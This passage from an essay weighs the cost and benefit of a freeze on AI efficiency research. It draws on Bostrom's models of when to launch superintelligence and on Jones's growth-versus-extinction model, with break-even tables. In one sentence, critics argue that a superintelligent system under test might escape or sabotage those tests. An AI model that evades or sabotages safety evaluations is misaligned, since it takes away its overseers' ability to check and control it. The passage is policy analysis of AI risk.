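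Unlikely outcomes account for much of both the forgone benefits and the reduction in risk, so an estimate based only on the most likely figures would leave out much of what is at stake. A 2% chance of losing 30 million lives a year amounts to an average of 600,000 a year, which equals the middle estimate. In the high case for risk, the freeze lowers the risk by 25 points, so a 6% chance that this case is right adds 1.5 points to the expected reduction.

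### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known person-affecting argument against long delays. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, whereas critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette. The surgery might kill the patient at once, but without it the risk of a fatal heart attack accumulates. Likewise, without superintelligence, nearly everyone now alive will die within several decades.

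His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. If it works, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

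(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below 97%. That cutoff depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the cutoff would be 33%.

The cutoff is also lower for people who care less about a year of life the further away it is. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the prospect of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years of life today, and the prospect of 40 years is worth about 18, so the cutoff falls from 97% to 44%.

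### How long to wait

Waiting can make sense if safety research lowers the risk in the meantime. In Bostrom's model, the chance of catastrophe falls by a steady proportion each year while people go on dying of other causes. The best time to launch is when the chance has dropped to

*P* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r* + *ρ*)

Here *m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (2.5%), *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate afterwards (0.07%), *r* the rate at which safety research reduces the risk, and *ρ* the discount rate. If the chance is already below *P*, the model recommends launching immediately. Without discounting, the formula gives these waiting times:

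| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | None | 1.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 4 years |
| 90% | 26 years | 15 years | 5 years |

Long delays are best only when the danger is very high and safety research is slow but still useful. A long wait is unnecessary if that research progresses very fast, and often pointless if it progresses very slowly.

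In the middle case for risk, 20 years of research halves the chance of extinction, from 10% to 5%. At that rate of progress, the best choice in the model is to launch at once unless the initial risk is above 41%, or above 27% with a 3% discount rate. In the high case, where the chance falls from 75% to 25% over 20 years, the best choice is to wait about 16 years.

However, the model overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives the right average lifespan, but only about 0.7% of people die each year because most are far from old age. With the actual rate, the threshold falls from 41% to about 16%. If safety research could cut a 10% risk to 7% in five years, a delay of two or three years would be worthwhile. The correction is weaker for longer delays, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

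Bostrom also expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it, because researchers could then test the system itself. He therefore advises moving quickly to that stage and then pausing for months or a few years, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A freeze on efficiency research would instead stop development while the dangerous system is still hypothetical. Scher and colleagues would answer that such a system might escape or sabotage the tests.

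### Delayed superintelligence and lost efficiency gains

The 1,400 years in Bostrom's calculation depend on superintelligence and do not measure the value of cheaper chatbots, better protein models or any other ordinary result of efficiency research. Bostrom doubts that AI short of superintelligence would quickly reduce death rates, because trials and distribution take time.

His argument applies to a freeze only as far as the freeze delays superintelligence. If a compute cap alone would have prevented superintelligence for the whole period, the freeze does not delay it, and the only loss is the much smaller one of ordinary medical progress. In the middle case for risk, a 20-year freeze lowers the chance of superintelligence in that time from 40% to 10%, so it causes a delay in 30% of cases.

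Suppose the delay in those cases averages ten years, that superintelligence has a 90% chance of going well, and that it would then end nearly all deaths. With 60 million deaths a year, the expected loss is

0.3 × 0.9 × 10 × 60 million = 162 million lives

That is 2% of people now alive, slightly more than the 1.5 percentage points of risk that the freeze removes. On these assumptions, the freeze is narrowly the worse choice under the person-affecting view. It becomes the better choice if superintelligence would prevent only half of those deaths during the ten years, which seems more realistic because hospitals are slow to adopt even proven treatments.

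### Objections to the life-expectancy calculation

One objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the chance of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would consider the certain killing monstrous, yet it is better than the gamble for anyone who cares at all about the future, because the survivors could have children and rebuild.

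In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy rises, not how much risk is acceptable. His later models include people's reluctance to gamble with the years they already have. He also thinks killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology to advance, even if the expected number of deaths is the same.

This answers part of the objection. But launching at very high risk can also be optimal in the model that includes safety progress. If the chance that everyone dies starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the model's optimal launch date is nine years later, when the chance is still 32%.

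Another objection is that medicine may advance a lot without superintelligence. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that the death rate from ageing would fall by 90% within five years. He never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, and most of his results assume that it won't happen. Even a smaller improvement, which let people expect to live another 80 years instead of 40, would lower the threshold in the middle case from 41% to 25%.

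People also care about things life expectancy doesn't measure, such as whether their children will have a future. Bostrom's argument implies that old and sick people should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less time to wait. But *full speed ahead*, by a 58-year-old who is more worried about dying in an AI catastrophe before turning 65, calls acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

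### Counting people who are not yet born

Bostrom's earlier work supports much longer delays. "Astronomical Waste" (2003) estimates how many people could live if civilisation spread through the local supercluster of galaxies. With about 10<sup>13</sup> stars and ten billion people around each, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years, the paper concludes that, on a utilitarian view, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

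Bostrom nonetheless concluded that reducing extinction risk matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and extinction would lose all of that time. If civilisation could last a billion years, one percentage point of extinction risk loses as much time, on average, as a ten-million-year delay. Someone who gives all possible future lives equal weight should therefore accept a freeze of any realistic length, even if it lowers the risk only slightly. Bostrom also noted that speed matters more on a person-affecting view, because people now alive would have to survive long enough to benefit.

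One objection is that the ten-million-year figure assumes civilisation would reach nearly its full size early in that billion years and then survive. If civilisation is likely to end within a few thousand years anyway, preventing extinction now saves much less.

Supporters of acceleration also reject any ethical theory in which the 8 billion people alive today hardly matter, as would happen if 10<sup>23</sup> possible people counted equally. They add that most people don't behave as if the distant future mattered much. Governments leave large debts to later generations, birth rates are falling, and societies spend far more on healthcare than on preventing extinction. Some supporters also doubt that delaying AI would make it much safer.

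The evidence about behaviour is mixed, because societies also spend very little on research explicitly aimed at ageing. Parents care greatly whether their children live full lives, which is a reason to avoid extinction that doesn't depend on people settling other galaxies. In one online debate, participants who accepted that advanced AI could save many lives gave figures from 0.01% to 1% for the extinction risk society would or should accept to get it a year sooner. Over a 30-year delay, those figures add up to between 0.3 and 30 percentage points.

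We can take future people into account without letting them outweigh everyone else. About 130 million babies are born each year. If, of future people, we count only those born in the next century, extinction eliminates roughly four times as many years of life as it does on the strict person-affecting view, and the break-even risk reduction falls by up to a factor of four.

Bostrom's timing model is just as sensitive to a small change in values. In the earlier case, where a 50% risk falls by 5% a year, the best launch date moves from 9 years away to about 22 if people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations. The risk remaining at launch then falls from 32% to 16%.

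### Growth against extinction

Economic benefits need a different kind of model, because money is worth less to people as they become richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, studies a society that can use AI to grow by 10% a year but runs some risk of extinction each year it does so. He writes the benefit that a person gets from consumption *c* as

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*<sup>1−γ</sup> / (1 − γ)

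or *ū* + log *c* when γ is 1. The constant *ū* makes being alive better than being dead. The number γ measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. If consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much when γ is 1, a quarter as much when γ is 2 and an eighth as much when γ is 3.

People also value staying alive more as they get richer. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average consumption. In Jones's model, society should keep using AI until that ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, it should stop when a year of life is worth ten times consumption.

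If γ is 1, the ratio rises so slowly that society should not stop until consumption has increased 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never start, for either value of γ.

A second version of the model calculates how large a one-off risk of extinction society should accept in return for AI. It assumes that, without AI, growth would be 2% and 1% of people would die each year.

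| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone, faster growth alone justifies building it when γ is close to 1 but not when γ is 2. When γ is 2 or higher, even infinite wealth hardly changes this result, because consumption can only make a person so much better off. The benefit of longer life has no such limit in the model, so halving the death rate makes a large risk acceptable again.

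Jones finds the results for γ of 1 or less unappealing because they imply that society should risk almost certain extinction for infinite wealth. Economists generally use values above 1. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds the same dividing line in a model where the danger grows as people get richer. When γ is above 1, society should tolerate very little extinction risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow. Bostrom uses a much lower value, 0.26, but he applies it to years of life instead of consumption, and the value of extra years seems to fall much more slowly than the value of extra money.

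Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk in Jones's results. If AI brings only infinite wealth and γ is 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. The second result assumes that society must adopt AI now or never. It is weak evidence against a temporary freeze, because later generations could still use the technology once the freeze ended.

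The original model leaves out the option of pausing to make AI safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds it. A correction in August 2025 fixed an error in the code that searched for the best length of pause, and under the corrected code, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

Like Bostrom, Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. He acknowledges that many people would disagree and that treating extinction as worse could lower all of his cutoffs.

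His value for a year of life also lets us compare output losses with extinction risk. The central estimate was that a freeze lowers annual economic growth by 0.2 percentage points. After 20 years, output would be about 4% lower. If that gap took another 20 years to close, the average person would lose the equivalent of 0.8 years of consumption, which is worth about 0.13 years of life. Extinction would take 40 years of life from that person, so the economic loss is about as bad as a 0.3-percentage-point increase in extinction risk. This figure is somewhat too high, because many people now alive would die before the gap closed. The value of γ makes little difference for a loss this small, and becomes decisive only if AI would have brought growth of 10% or more.

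### Assumptions that reverse the verdict

With *s* at 20%, the deaths from a 20-year freeze are also equivalent to about 0.3 points of extinction risk. Adding the loss of output brings the break-even to roughly 0.6 points. The table shows the break-even with one or two assumptions changed at a time.

| Assumption | Break-even (points) | Further risk removed by the freeze (points) | Is the freeze worthwhile? |
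|---|---|---|---|
| Middle estimates throughout | 0.6 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Efficiency research would double the pace of medical progress | 1.8 | 1.5 | No, narrowly |
| Superintelligence would end nearly all deaths | 2.6 | 1.5 | No |
| The cap holds well alone and superintelligence is fairly safe | 0.6 | 0.05 | No |
| Safety research achieves nothing during the freeze | 0.6 | 0 | No |
| Efficient methods get round the cap and superintelligence is very dangerous | 0.6 | 25 | Yes |
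| The cap holds well alone, but all future people count equally | Near 0 | 0.05 | Yes |

The result depends more on the estimates of risk than on those of ordinary benefits. Doubling the pace of medical progress triples the break-even figure, while the risk removed varies 500-fold between the low and high cases. Better data on drug development or economic growth would therefore do little to settle the question for someone unsure whether a cap would hold.

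The row on safety research slightly understates the case for the freeze. If the danger stayed the same but arrived 20 years later, people now alive would still get those 20 years. On a strict person-affecting view that is a benefit, and it is larger the more dangerous superintelligence is.

Some of these assumptions also tend to be true together. Jones points out that AI is most likely to threaten extinction in the same circumstances where it would greatly raise living standards. Combining the highest estimate of benefits with the lowest estimate of risk, or the reverse, is possible but needs a separate argument.

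### Five years or thirty

In the formula, deaths grow with the square of the freeze's length, so a 30-year freeze leads to 36 times as many deaths as a five-year one. The risk figures below are assumptions that extend the middle case to freezes of other lengths.

| | 5 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths not averted | 1.5 million | 54 million |
| Shortfall in output when the freeze ends | 1% | 6% |
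| Break-even | 0.04 points | 1.4 points |
| Chance of superintelligence in that time, cap only | 5% | 60% |
| Same chance, cap and freeze | 2% | 15% |
| Chance it kills everyone if built in that time | 10% | 10% |
| Same chance if built later | 7% | 4% |
| Further risk removed by the freeze | 0.1 points | 2.7 points |

For both freezes, the estimated reduction in risk is worth about twice the forgone benefits, a margin well within the uncertainty of the estimates. The five-year freeze forgoes few benefits but reduces risk only slightly, because the compute cap would probably hold that long without it. Without the decades-long freeze, the cap would erode, so that freeze reduces risk much more, though it also forgoes far more benefits.

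The five-year column probably overstates the cost, since existing models would still yield new gains for most of that time. It may also understate the benefit. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year under a five-year cap, developers would get 243 times as much out of the same chips when the cap ended. Bostrom lists such a build-up among the ways a pause could backfire, since it might lead to a sudden and more dangerous jump in capability. Adding a freeze to even a short cap would prevent the part of the jump that comes from algorithms. That benefit is lost if researchers keep working in secret or if the cap stays in place.

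Each extra year of a freeze also leads to more deaths than the one before. On the same assumptions, extending a freeze from four years to five leads to about 540,000 more deaths, compared with 3.5 million for extending one from 29 years to 30. The gain in safety from each extra year probably shrinks. Both are reasons to start with a short freeze and require a new decision to extend it, with stronger evidence each time. The main argument against this is that the cap weakens every year without a freeze, so if the treaty's other limits depended on the freeze, letting it lapse in year 15 would be more dangerous than never having started it.

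Bostrom warns that a temporary moratorium could, through renewal, become permanent without anyone formally deciding that it should. Leaders who are neither very old nor very sick may be content to wait another few decades, and by then their successors will have the same reason to wait. None of the break-even figures apply to a permanent freeze, because they all assume that research eventually resumes and medicine catches up.
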